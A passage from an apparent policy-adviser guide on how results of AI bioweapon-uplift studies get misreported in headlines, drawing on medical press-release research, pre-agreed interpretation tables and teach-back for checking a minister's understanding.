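| OpenAI, opening summary | "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy | An uncertain estimate became an upper limit |
| Anders, headline | "only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon" | Better written answers became an easier weapon |
| Bloomberg, headline | "little risk" | The size of an improvement became a level of danger |
| Business Insider, first sentence | "only a slight chance" | The size of an improvement became a probability |
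| Quartz, first sentence | "doesn't pose a risk" | A small effect became none |

The change from size to probability is easy to miss. A mild improvement for every attacker is different from a slight chance that any attacker gets help. OpenAI had estimated the size of the improvement but had not tried to measure the chance that any attacker gets help.

Most of the qualifications were still included, but lower down. Bloomberg quoted OpenAI's statement that the uplift was "not large enough to be conclusive". Quartz followed its first sentence with a warning that we are not "in the clear", and later reported OpenAI's view that GPT-4 may increase experts' access to information. The forum post about OpenAI's study noted that the sample was too small to detect small effects. After a reader pointed out Gary Marcus's criticism of the statistics, the post's writer added a note about the criticism but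 left "no effect" in the title.

At least one news report included the footnote about total accuracy but overstated it. The link blog entry *OpenAI says there’s only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons* quotes the report's statement that GPT-4 gave "all participants" a statistically significant advantage. OpenAI's footnote was conditional and did not specify which participants it covered. Readers could therefore conclude from accounts of the same study either that GPT-4 posed no risk or that it had significantly helped everybody.

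### Where the qualifications get lost

Medical researchers have measured this process on a larger scale. In *Misrepresentation of randomized controlled trials in press releases and news coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) examined 70 press releases about randomised trials. They found spin in the conclusions of 40% of the papers' abstracts, in 47% of the press releases and in 51% of the 41 news stories they could match to a trial.

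Most of the spin therefore began in the abstract. Press releases were 5.6 times as likely to contain spin if the abstract's conclusion did (interval 2.8 to 11.1), and no other factor examined was clearly associated with spin in the press release. An adviser who finds a misleading headline should check the abstract before blaming the journalist.

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the journal articles they described and with 668 news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it was stronger than the one in the journal article.

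| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News with it, if the press release had it | News with it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims about cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal results to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration of their own, but much less often than they repeated exaggeration from the universities' press releases. Exaggerated press releases did not clearly get more coverage, so the universities may have gained little from them. The study was observational, and some topics may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate, so the table cannot show how much the news would improve if press releases did.

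Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested that in *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial of 312 press releases from nine press offices. They matched the headline and main claims of some releases to the strength of the evidence, and added to others an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the press release was assigned a matched headline, and in 52% otherwise. Statements about cause and effect appeared in 15% of news stories when the press release had one added and in 10% when it did not, a difference that chance could explain.

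These gains are small, partly because press offices did not always use the wording they were assigned. When a press release's headline matched the evidence, 60% of news headlines did too, compared with 32% for the rest. This comparison is no longer randomised, so it may overstate the benefit of careful wording. The share of press releases that got coverage was 55% whether or not the researchers had assigned them to careful headlines and claims, which should reassure press officers who worry that careful wording reduces coverage.

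None of these three studies focused on null results, which are particularly easy to misstate. The headline is often "X does not work", which is short and definite, while an accurate one needs a range. The best protection is probably for the organisation to write an accurate headline itself. For the Active Site trial, it could be "Trial too small to show whether AI doubles beginners' lab success". If someone else writes the headline, the organisation should at least ask to see it next to the confidence interval.

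### Agreeing on the reading before the results arrive

People agree much more easily on what a result would mean before they know who will like it. METR found it useful to have predictions on record before the Active Site results came out, and it advises developers to think in advance about which results should trigger safeguards. OpenAI ended its GPT-4 study by asking how it could set "tripwire" thresholds ahead of time.

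For a minister's office, the agreement can fit on one page. The version below is for an invented larger trial in which a doubling of the success rate is the smallest effect that matters. The range is the 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it.

| Possible result | Agreed reading | Agreed action |
|---|---|---|
| The range lies entirely below 2 | AI does not double beginners' success at these tasks | Reconsider the rule, after checking the evidence on experts |
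| The range includes both 1 and 2 | The trial cannot tell whether AI doubles success or makes no difference | Keep the rule and set a new review date |
| The range lies above 1 and includes 2 | AI helps, and may double success | Keep the rule |
| The range lies entirely above 2 | AI more than doubles success | Tighten the rule |
| Almost nobody finishes in either group | The tasks were too hard to measure help | Keep the rule and pay for a trial with more achievable tasks |

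Officials should also ask how likely each result is. With 250 people per group and a success rate of 6.6% without AI, a model that gave no help would produce the first result only a little more than half the time. A minister who expects the trial to settle the question should know that before paying for it. The office can also draft the one-sentence summary for each row in advance, so that people improvise less on the day.

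Officials can depart from the agreement if, for example, participants break the rules or a much better model appears halfway through. They should write down why, so that readers can tell whether they had a good reason or just disliked the result.

Officials deciding what a large gain would justify can start with the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts of outbreak risk after a fivefold gain.

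Every row also needs a review date, which should be in the briefing itself, as in the paragraph above. METR proposes large trials about twice a year, which suggests reviewing the advice every six months. The office should review it sooner if results from another trial come out or a developer removes its safeguards. "Mid-2025 models" should replace "current models" throughout, so that sentences copied from the briefing stay true.

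### Asking the reader to explain it back

Doctors and nurses use **teach-back** to check whether a patient has understood. They ask the patient to explain the plan in their own words, because most people answer yes to "Is that clear?" If the patient gets it wrong, they explain it differently and ask again. They usually open with something like "I want to check that I explained this properly", which puts the burden on the doctor or nurse.

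The need to check understanding is easier to demonstrate than the benefit. In *Closing the loop*, Schillinger, Piette and colleagues (2003) recorded consultations between 38 doctors and 74 patients with diabetes who had difficulty with health information. The doctors checked understanding or recall for only 15 of the 124 new ideas they introduced. Patients whose doctors did check had about nine times the odds of better-than-average blood sugar control. But the confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 74.9, and doctors who check may be better doctors in other ways, so this statistically significant result deserves almost as much caution as an inconclusive null.

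A randomised trial by Fink, Prochazka and colleagues (2010), reported in *Enhancement of surgical informed consent by addition of repeat back*, found a more modest benefit among 575 patients who were about to have an operation. Those who had to repeat back the main points before signing the consent form averaged 71.4% on a test of understanding, compared with 68.2% for the others, so the method helped by only about three points. Neither study tested ministers reading about statistics.

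After the briefing, the adviser could take a moment to ask, "How would you put this to a colleague?" A minister who replies "AI doesn't help beginners" has made the usual mistake. "They've found that it's dangerous" is the opposite mistake, perhaps made because the recommendation to keep the safeguards was more memorable than the finding. "They couldn't tell whether it doubles the success rate" is right, even without numbers.

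The adviser should then ask the minister what result would change the decision. A good answer might be "a trial that ruled out a doubling". If the minister replies that no result would, the rule doesn't depend on this kind of evidence, and the adviser should learn this before recruitment starts for a trial of 900 people.
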